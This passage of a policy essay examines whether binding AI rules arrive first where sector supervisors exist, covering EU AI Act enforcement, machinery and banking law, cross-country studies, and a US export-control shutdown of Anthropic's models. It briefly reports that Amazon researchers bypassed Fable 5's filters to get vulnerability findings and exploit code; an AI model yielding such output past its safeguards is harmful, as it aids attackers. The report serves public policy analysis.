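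By the definitions used so far, the Act's duties on model makers apply and officials have started checking compliance. Enforcement also requires action on a breach, and by early December 2026 there was no public record of a fine, a restriction or an order to change a model. In October the Commission had not finished its procedural rules for fines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*). The Commission nevertheless considers the Act enforced. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

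Four months is a short time, though. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and did not fine the company until December 2025. An evaluation of a model by the Office's own staff would be a better early sign than a fine for bad paperwork, which would reveal little about safety. Signatories to an open letter that Uuk summarizes similarly want the EU to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

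### Two lists of products

The Act lists existing product safety laws in an annex with two sections. Section A includes laws on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to check the product. The Act's high-risk requirements then apply directly, alongside the older law, and the manufacturer normally proves compliance with both in one assessment.

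Section B includes laws on aircraft, cars, trains and ships. The Act mostly does not apply directly to products covered by these laws. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under each sector's law, which is one reason for EASA's proposals on AI in aviation. A manufacturer of these products has to comply only with its sector's rules, so it has no new AI duty until those rules impose one.

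The European Union shifted the balance towards sector law in July 2026, but less than some industries wanted:

- Machinery moved from Section A to Section B.
- For products still in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements because the product's own law gives equal or better protection. The limits may not reduce the overall level of protection.
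- Seven more articles of the EU's aviation regulation now tell the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account.
- Medical devices stayed in Section A.

The second change could greatly affect medical devices. If device law already requires a manufacturer to identify and control risks as thoroughly as the Act does, the Commission could remove the Act's version of that duty. It could keep the Act's requirements on training data if device law has no equivalent. How much of the Act still applies to these devices will depend on comparisons the Commission has yet to make. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a separate bill on those devices.

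### A saw that watches for hands

Suppose an industrial saw uses a camera and a neural network to stop the blade when a hand comes too close, and the network keeps learning from images in the workshop. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to check such safety components, so the system would have been high-risk under the original AI Act.

A machinery engineer would start by calculating how far away the hand must be when the system begins to react. If a hand moves at 1.6 metres per second, and the system needs 0.1 seconds to recognize it and another 0.15 seconds to stop the blade, the hand travels 40 centimetres before the blade stops. The system therefore has to begin reacting while the hand is at least that far away.

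That calculation assumes that the network recognizes the hand. If its training images showed only bare hands, it might miss one in a dark glove. If it missed one hand in 1,000 and workers reached towards the blade ten times a day, it would fail about once every 100 working days. The AI Act's requirements on training data, accuracy and robustness address this second problem.

Under the original plan, the company would have had to satisfy both laws from August 2027. Since the amendments, only the Machinery Regulation applies to the saw in full, and the Commission has to add requirements to that regulation that reflect those in the AI Act.

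| | Before the amendments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the AI requirements | The AI Act, alongside the Machinery Regulation | The Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them |
| Starting date | August 2027 | By August 2028 |
| Check before sale | An outside body, against both laws | An outside body, against the Machinery Regulation |
| Penalties | The AI Act's, up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, plus national penalties under machinery law | National penalties under machinery law |

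The saw will still be regulated in the meantime. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, notes that the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full even though its standards on AI are not ready. Some of those requirements already cover machine learning. For example, a machine that changes its own behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space and keep a record of safety decisions. The EU adopted these rules in June 2023, a year before the AI Act, and they apply before the Act's high-risk requirements do. This supports the hypothesis better than anything in the Act's own timetable, although machine makers need no licence and the authorities that oversee them are weaker than bank supervisors.

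The company benefits mainly by no longer having to work out how two laws fit together. It gets little extra time, because the deadline for AI in other regulated products is also August 2028. The main risk for workers is that the Commission could miss its deadline or write weaker requirements, and the Act would no longer provide the missing protections.

### Banks keep their own supervisors

The Act treats AI that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The authority that already supervises a financial institution also enforces the Act's high-risk rules there, unless the country chooses another authority that coordinates with it. Under Recital 158, supervisors can build these checks into their existing procedures. A bank examiner could therefore ask about the Act's requirements while reviewing the bank's other models on the same visit.

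An unlicensed online lender would have the same duties from the same date, but it would deal with whichever general authority its country had chosen. If the hypothesis holds here, the authorities should differ in how often they check compliance after December 2027.

The European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's national bank supervisors, compared the Act with banking and payments law in November 2025, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions. It described the Act as complementary to banking law, which already has many similar rules on governance, risk management and data, but expected that banks and supervisors would need to make some effort to combine the two. It saw no immediate need to issue new guidelines.

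The Act had already allowed for this overlap. For instance, a bank that follows the internal governance rules in banking law automatically satisfies most of the Act's duty to have a quality management system. The Authority's conclusion is plausible, though the Authority represents supervisors who would rather not rewrite their rulebooks. The conclusion also suggests that supervised firms will find a general AI law cheaper to comply with, because they already have much of what it requires.

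### Whether sector law is the better home

The main argument for moving machinery was duplication. German machine makers had pressed for the change, and the European Union accepted that the two laws "might lead to overlaps". Preparing two sets of documents about the same camera costs money without making the saw any safer, and the expense is hardest on small manufacturers. If the laws use slightly different definitions, the company also needs a lawyer to work out which one applies.

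Supporters of the sector route also point to expertise: someone who has certified saws for twenty years knows how they injure people. This is a weaker reason to move a product to Section B than it seems, because the Act already assigns inspection of Section A products to the sector's own authorities by default. Moving saws to Section B changed the rules inspectors would apply but kept the same inspectors.

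The amending law itself contains the case against the sector route. According to one recital, the Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on a model, and complements product laws "without duplicating them". Yet the same law moves machinery out of the Act to avoid overlaps, which is consistent with the recital only if the Commission faithfully copies the AI-specific requirements into machinery law.

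Experts in a product may not be experts in machine learning, either. The engineer who calculated the 40 centimetres may not know how to test whether the network recognizes gloves. Product safety laws also focus on injuries, so they may do little for a patient whose diagnosis is less accurate because the training data included few people of the same ethnicity.

Protection could also become uneven. The Commission has to add AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028, but the other laws in Section B have no such deadline. Under the amending law, they are expected to incorporate the requirements only "in due course".

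## Counts of AI rules across countries

The cases so far come from places with well-documented rules, so they may not be typical. Three studies from 2026 counted AI rules or documents across countries or sectors, but none set out to test whether supervisors lead to earlier rules. The study by Schwab and colleagues is the most useful because they recorded who issued each rule and whether that body had enforcement powers.

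### Twenty jurisdictions, 101 instruments

In June and July 2026, five researchers searched for rules on general-purpose AI in the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, including Kenya, Peru, Japan and the United Kingdom. They chose places with no frontier developer of their own, which excluded the United States and China. They included a statute, regulation, guideline or strategy if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it addressed a risk specific to such models, such as help with biological weapons. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing AI, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

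Researchers found 101 instruments containing 382 relevant provisions. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, so an absence in their data means that they searched and found no relevant provision. A language model proposed much of the coding, a researcher checked each record against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The European Union and Brazil account for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

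The entry test for the count would exclude a rule on software that examines retinas or on an ordinary credit-scoring model. The count therefore leaves out the kinds of AI that supervisors have dealt with longest, so it tests the hypothesis only on how they responded to the newest kind.

### Guidance for finance, statutes for other fields

Twenty-five of the 101 instruments cover a single sector. They contain 97 provisions, of which 21 concern financial services, 17 digital services, 12 criminal law, 11 elections and 10 the courts. The rest concern children's safety, health, cybersecurity and market competition.

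Finance has about 5 percent of all provisions but 27 percent of the enforceable guidance. Schwab and colleagues coded 55 provisions as "enforceable soft law", their term for such guidance, and 15 of these are in financial documents from the United Arab Emirates, Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Finance's share is high partly because the coding depends on the issuing body's powers. The figure shows that supervisors are writing to firms about general-purpose AI, but it doesn't show whether the firms comply.

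There are a few hints that supervisors' guidance can work like binding law. An expert who reviewed the Emirati entries said the central bank's guidance does, because a bank that ignores it risks its licence. But experts reported similar effects where no licence was at stake. Japanese ministries' guidance carries weight partly because companies want government contracts. In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended more openness about AI, although industry had at first resisted.

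None of the five financial documents is binding law, which is a bigger problem for the strict version of the hypothesis. Most of the binding sector rules are in other fields. Britain's 12 binding provisions are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Brazil's binding rules come from criminal law, a resolution on AI in the courts and a rule on election material, and Peru's come from a criminal statute. Australia has a binding online safety standard.

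Most of these fields, including criminal law, have no supervisor that licenses firms. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, can investigate and fine platforms, but platforms don't need its permission to operate. Elections and courts have bodies that are closer to supervisors, since electoral authorities register candidates and Brazil's National Council of Justice governs the courts, but neither resembles a bank supervisor.

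These fields have older laws that lawmakers could extend. For example, a country that already bans real images of child abuse can amend that law to cover AI-generated ones. Schwab and colleagues found that about half of the 90 prohibitions on particular uses of AI are in binding law, compared with about a fifth of the 24 prohibitions on what a system can do. Prohibitions of the second kind have no older law to build on. This difference favours the alternative explanation that an existing statute is enough to speed up a rule.

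A statute without a supervisor may lack a way to detect breaches, though. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 don't specify one. Many of these are in criminal statutes or ethics charters that depend on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to a company's reputation. New York City's hiring law, which came early, similarly relied on complaints that hardly anyone made. Conditional prohibitions more often specify a way to detect breaches, and most belong to administrative regimes that already have officials to check compliance.

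### Comparing the dates

Schwab and colleagues did not analyse which sector came first, but their sources have dates. The comparison below covers the earliest binding instrument in the study for each of the five countries with a financial document.

| Country | Earliest binding instrument | Financial document |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act, October 2023 | Joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience, May 2026 |
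| United Arab Emirates | Data protection rules in Dubai's financial free zone, 2023 | Central bank guidance, February 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Framework Act, January 2025 | Financial sector guidelines, January 2026 |
| India | Rules for online intermediaries, February 2026 | Committee report, August 2025 |
| Israel | None | Anti-money-laundering guidance, September 2025 |

In three of the five countries, binding law came before the financial guidance. India's financial document came first by six months, but it is only advisory. Even the wider version of the hypothesis, which counts enforceable guidance, fits these countries poorly.

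As in aviation, however, the order in Britain depends on whether only texts written specifically for AI count. The Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, which can cover language models, came out five months before the Online Safety Act. They are not among the five financial documents, presumably because the authority wrote them for models in general. If they counted, finance would come first in Britain.

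### Old institutions, but mostly not supervisors

The instruments name 144 bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI. Governments created 31 of them for AI, and the other 113 already existed. Only four of the 31 new bodies have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office so far only proposed in a bill.

About 69 of the 144 bodies (48 percent) have enforcement powers. These include about 65 of the 113 older bodies (58 percent) and four of the 31 new ones (13 percent). A government that wants an AI rule enforced soon will usually have to give the job to an older body.

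Part of this gap reflects what governments wanted. Many of the new bodies are institutes that test models or give advice, and the governments that set them up may not have wanted them to impose fines. The researchers also recorded each body's general powers, whether or not it had ever used them on AI.

Fewer than a quarter of the bodies are sector regulators. The largest group is ministries and departments, with 53, followed by sector regulators (33), advisory bodies (21) and data-protection authorities (15). Governments have clearly relied on institutions they already had, but most of those institutions don't license anyone.

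Schwab and colleagues consider the number of sector rules consistent with reliance on existing institutions, but they offer that explanation only as a hypothesis for later research. That seems right, because their data cover what governments did with the institutions they had, not what the same governments would have done without them. A government with little interest in AI might also hand the subject to an existing ministry.

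### Korea's statute and Britain's regulators

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes South Korea as having a comprehensive AI statute and the United Kingdom as relying on its existing sector regulators. The researchers chose their eight jurisdictions for contrast, so these two countries are illustrations rather than a representative sample.

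Korea's AI Framework Act puts duties on "AI business operators", which include both developers of models and companies that deploy them. It also defines a class of models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, are among the most advanced and meet a test of severity. The EU's default threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, though a company can contest its model's classification. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's stricter duties by default but stay outside the Korean class.

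In the sample, only Korea and the European Union have put binding duties on model developers through their own legislation. Korea did so without an existing supervisor for those companies, which counts against the hypothesis. Its financial supervisor issued voluntary guidelines a year after Korea's legislation became law, although these consolidated earlier guidance.

But the Act created no channel for reporting serious incidents. Among the Korean instruments, only the financial guidelines include one, and they use a reporting system that banks already had. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a notice for developers of the largest models that might fill part of the gap. Korea could impose duties on unsupervised companies by statute, but it had a system for receiving reports only where there was already a supervisor.

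In a March 2023 white paper, Britain asked existing regulators to apply common principles in their own fields. By the end of July 2026 it had 16 instruments on general-purpose AI, but none of their binding provisions put a duty on a company for making a model. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on cyber resilience. The competition authority promised to monitor the market for the large models that other companies build products on. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, but companies choose which ones to submit, and it cannot order changes.

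Britain has probably come closest to a national trial of relying on existing supervisors. Its regulators mostly issued guidance, as bank supervisors did elsewhere, and the binding rules on general-purpose AI came from Parliament.

### Speed at the price of reach

Schwab and colleagues argue that sector rules gain speed and enforceability but lose reach. Sector rules are faster because they don't have to go through the legislature. Brazil's general AI bill dates from May 2023 and had not passed by July 2026. Meanwhile, the National Council of Justice issued a binding resolution on AI in the courts that includes a duty to report incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the electoral court adopted a rule for people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Both bodies already had the authority to write rules for their own fields. This is good evidence that existing authority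 speeds up rule-making, although neither body supervises an industry through licences.

Nobody measured how quickly supervisors act across the sample, and Korea's financial guidelines show that a supervisor can be slower than a legislature. The limited reach of sector supervisors is better documented. Suppose a bank and a travel agency rent the same language model, and an update makes it invent facts more often. The bank's supervisor can tell the bank to stop using the model, but it can't tell the lab to fix the model, and it can do nothing for the travel agency's customers.

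Every enforceable provision in the sector instruments concerns a system already in use inside a supervised organisation. Only 25 of the 97 sector provisions apply to companies that provide AI. Four of those 25 call for evaluation of the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable.

Incident reports have a similar limit. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, and none requires anyone to combine reports from different companies. If the bank and the hospital each reported the invented facts to their own authority, nobody would be responsible for noticing that both had the same fault. AI regulators could learn from financial supervisors, some of whose rules already require firms to group incidents and look for a common cause.

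Guidance is also easier to withdraw than a statute. American bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026 without a vote in Congress, whereas opponents of Colorado's AI Act had to persuade the legislature to replace it.

### 684 American documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The documents' last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model scored how fully each document covered 14 sectors. To get the top score, a document had to describe governance measures clearly, usually in several sentences.

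| Sector | Documents that mention it | Documents with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 282 (68%) |
| Public administration | 392 | 269 (69%) |
| Information | 310 | 139 (45%) |
| Education | 220 | 52 (24%) |
| Professional and technical services | 192 | 27 (14%) |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 67 (39%) |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 36 (39%) |
| Real estate | 48 | 8 (17%) |

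Finance appears in 14 percent of the documents and national security in 61 percent. Hung and colleagues compared these figures with a survey of 272 experts, whose median answer was that finance is "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of 24 AI risks. Only a fifth of the documents on AI fraud, scams and manipulation mention finance.

Banks have some of the strongest supervisors in the country, yet federal officials and legislators have written less about AI in banking than about AI in schools. On one reading, this contradicts the hypothesis that binding AI rules tend to appear first in sectors with existing supervisors. It also fits poorly with the rival explanation that rules come first where the stakes are highest, because the experts consider finance highly exposed.

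Alternatively, supervised sectors may need fewer texts about AI because older law already covers it. AGORA generally leaves out laws that affect AI without being about it, so it would miss the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the default rule that puts new kinds of medical device in the strictest class. Hung and colleagues accept that existing law may already deal with some of these risks, and they warn against treating thin coverage as proof of weak regulation.

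The cases favour the second reading, but if both high and low counts of AI documents support the hypothesis, no count could contradict it. Anyone who attributes a low count to an older rule should have to name that rule and show when an authority applied it to AI. That is easy for bank models and aircraft software, but it would be harder for a hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise patients' notes, because device law may not cover that use.

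Public administration and national security are poor comparisons for finance and health care. Many federal documents contain instructions for federal agencies, and a government doesn't need to license its own agencies before giving them orders. Comparisons with other private sectors are more relevant, and the results are mixed. Finance and health care get detailed treatment more often than education, professional services or real estate, but less often than the information sector, a broad category that includes software and media companies as well as licensed telecoms firms.

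Even this comparison is weak evidence about binding rules. The 684 documents include proposals as well as enacted texts, and each counts once, whether it is a major executive order or a narrow bill. The set also excludes state law, and states do most insurance regulation.

### Binding sector rules in 24 countries

The writing group for Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China, on 130 yes-or-no indicators. Indicator 1.1.5 is whether a sector authority "has issued binding AI-specific rules for its sector", which is close to what is needed to test the strict version of the hypothesis.

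However, the report gives results only for groups of indicators. More than half of the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" in the group that contains this indicator, which covers laws, policies and ethical rules. A country could qualify with any one of six kinds of law or bill, plus a record of an authority acting on a specific AI product. A country with a general AI law and no sector rules could therefore qualify, as could one with sector rules and no general law.

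Separate answers for each country would be more useful. If the hypothesis is right, countries with binding sector rules and no general AI law should outnumber those with a general law and no sector rules. Countries with both wouldn't help test the hypothesis, because the indicators record whether a rule exists, not when it was introduced. It would still be worth copying Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's standard for implementation indicators, which requires records of actual enforcement, exercises or responses to incidents rather than just the adoption of a rule.

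### Measuring the wait for a first rule

None of these studies measured how long a sector waited for its first AI rule. A dataset that did would have one row for each activity in each country, such as mortgage lending by Canadian banks or hiring by Brazilian employers. It would include activities with no AI rule, and for each row researchers would record:

- the year in which AI became common in the activity;
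- whether a public body could already license, inspect and punish the firms before that year;
- whether an older statute already covered the harm;
- the dates when an authority first applied an older rule to AI, first issued AI guidance and first adopted a binding AI rule;
- the dates when the binding rule took effect, when an official first checked compliance and when an authority first acted on a breach;
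- how much harm a failure could do, as rated by people who don't know whether the activity has a supervisor.

The second item would stop researchers from crediting a rule to powers that the rule itself created, as they might with California's permits for driverless cars.

Datasets of AI rules need to include activities that have no rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers follow five supervised and five unsupervised activities for ten years. The supervised activities all get binding rules, after 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 years. Only two of the unsupervised ones do, after 2 and 4 years. Someone who looked only at the rules would find an average wait of five years with a supervisor and three without, and might conclude that supervisors delay rules, because the three activities that got no rule would be missing from the data.

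Counting all the time spent waiting gives the opposite answer. There were five rules for the supervised activities in 25 years of waiting, or 0.2 a year, and two for the unsupervised ones in 36 years (2 + 4 + 10 + 10 + 10), or about 0.06 a year. Schwab and colleagues recorded absences by country and type of provision, but not by activity, so this calculation can't be done with their data.

Researchers could then compare bank lending with unlicensed online lending. The dates of checks and enforcement would be hardest to collect, because bank examiners' findings and some insurers' filings are confidential.

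## Frontier labs in the United States

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-licensing power to force two of the world's most capable AI models off the market, although no federal agency supervised the company that made them. By then, a California statute had bound the same company for more than five months without requiring a licence or assigning it a supervisor.

### Ten days from disclaimer to shutdown

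In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, this announcement led to the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

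Under the framework, a lab could ask whether a model it was developing counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. The lab could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The order does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

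A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got around the filters and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

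The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, but he did not mention the restrictions on Fable 5 in his letter, Fortune (2026) reported. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including looking for security problems proactively, according to DW. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

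OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6 on the day that Lutnick eased the Mythos controls, but it released the model to only around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said that the government had asked it to start with a small group, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. It waited 12 days, until the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, although no law required it to.

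### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers American export controls. It usually publishes a rule that lists what companies may not send abroad without a licence. BIS can instead send a single company a private "is informed" letter, and the company immediately needs a licence for the transactions in the letter. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first.

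BIS had often sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. These letters usually concern particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, which calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

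A company that wilfully breaks export law risks criminal prosecution, so the letter was a binding rule even under the strict version of the hypothesis, though it applied to only one company and two models.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered people from every country and didn't specify which military-intelligence use the models made possible. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

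### Is an answer an export?

Suppose a Canadian engineer living in Seattle on a temporary work visa asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet. Under the "deemed export" rule, the law treats a company that releases controlled technology to her in Seattle as having exported it to Canada. If Fable 5 is controlled technology and answering her question releases it, Anthropic needs an export licence to provide that answer.

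The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether a model's answer to an engineer counts as a release of technology. The engineer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival lab asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But ordinary software has the same problem. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

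Rozenshtein suggests Commerce could also argue that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. This theory would cover dangerous answers but not the spreadsheet. To block every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the two. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but he points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. The House would hardly have needed that bill if existing law clearly covered such access.

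No court has decided whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after foreign users regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. BIS could therefore send a similar letter to another company, which would face the same legal uncertainty.

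### The dispute over the danger

The administration presented the letter as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein's summary, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said this made a cyber weapon operable. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its systems, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Buying time to patch is a reasonable aim if a new model finds flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

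Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique added nothing to what attackers already had. In its tests, older models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

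Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right. A regulator with a published standard would at least have had to answer Anthropic's main point by showing what the bypass gave an attacker that other models didn't.

The government was also in a political quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the defense secretary celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. That request weakens the theory that the whole episode was a punishment for Anthropic, though the quarrel may still have made officials quicker to act.

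The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), both criticise the outcome as de facto licensing. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, asks whether the government now has a kill switch to use whenever someone finds a vulnerability. The Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism, arguing that under secret rules a president could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party's.

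Most of these critics accept that the government should have some power over frontier models. Transformer says that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this intervention "the worst version" of a licensing regime because officials acted arbitrarily and after the release. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set by statute.

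### A licensing power without a mandate for AI safety

The federal government acted three days after Anthropic released the models, far faster than any legislature could have. This fits the argument that binding rules take less effort where a supervisor already exists. BIS could stop the models with very little extra work because it already had a statute, staff, penalties and a type of letter that takes effect at once.

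However, BIS was hardly a supervisor of AI labs. It licenses exports and can inspect and punish exporters, but it had no register of labs, no staff who examined their models and no standard for judging whether a model was safe. At a July hearing, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, whether the bureau had done its own analysis. He answered that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, handles that work (S&P Global, 2026).

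CAISI tests frontier models but can't order a company to do anything. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers were less alarmed than the department that acted. A bank examiner who finds a dangerous model can start the process that leads to a penalty, but in this case the office with the expertise didn't have the power to act.

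When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Kessler told the committee that BIS's "is informed" letters don't require those departments' approval, and that this one had no interagency review. The letter also gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern, whereas IDx could find out from the FDA what evidence its retinal software needed.

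An export power is also poorly suited to controlling dangerous models. BIS could restrict only foreign users, and the letter shut out Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. If the company had verified its users' citizenship or residency, it could have kept serving every citizen and permanent resident in the country, including criminals. Even under Commerce's theory, a lab could run a dangerous model internally with American staff without exporting anything. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication.

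The episode supports the idea that governments in a hurry use the powers they already have. It is weaker evidence that binding rules tend to appear first in sectors with existing supervisors, because BIS did not already supervise the labs.

### The framework that outsiders can't read

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the start of August. Officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

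The framework resembles the enforceable guidance that bank supervisors issue. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler made the threat behind the framework clear, replying that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination ...". But any bank could read the 2011 guidance on models, whereas a lab outside the meetings doesn't know what the government expects.

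A lab might cooperate even if it thought BIS would lose in court. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model earns $20 million a day. Waiting 12 days, as OpenAI did, costs $240 million. A 19-day shutdown costs $380 million, plus perhaps $820 million from customers who leave because they can't rely on the product. If waiting removes the risk of a shutdown, it pays whenever the lab puts that risk above 20 percent (240 ÷ 1,200). If no customers left, the risk would have to be above 63 percent (240 ÷ 380).

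After the June order, a separate Just Security essay argued that the courts would quickly block any attempt to impose mandatory licensing without a statute. That may be right, but no judge will rule on a request if labs agree to all of them.

In September the White House added a public agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, outside audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. The commitment is easier to read than the August framework but has less backing.

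### California's SB 53

California put binding duties on frontier labs by passing a statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

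- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, with a summary of their risk assessments;
- report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- send the same office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

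The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An example is a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon.

Under SB 53, a lab in California that uses its best model only internally must still tell the state what it thinks the risks are. This duty matters because Chinese registration rules, and probably the EU's duties on general-purpose models, don't cover internal use. However, the state has to rely on the lab's own assessment, because SB 53 gives no official the right to test the model.

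The Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, but it can't license, inspect or fine a lab. Only the attorney general can enforce the main duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of annual revenue, or $600 million for a lab with $20 billion in revenue.

SB 53 gives companies a lot of say over their own duties, because each lab writes its own safety framework and the state can penalize it for breaking the promises it makes there. A lab that promises little can be penalized for less, although it still has to address the subjects that the statute lists.

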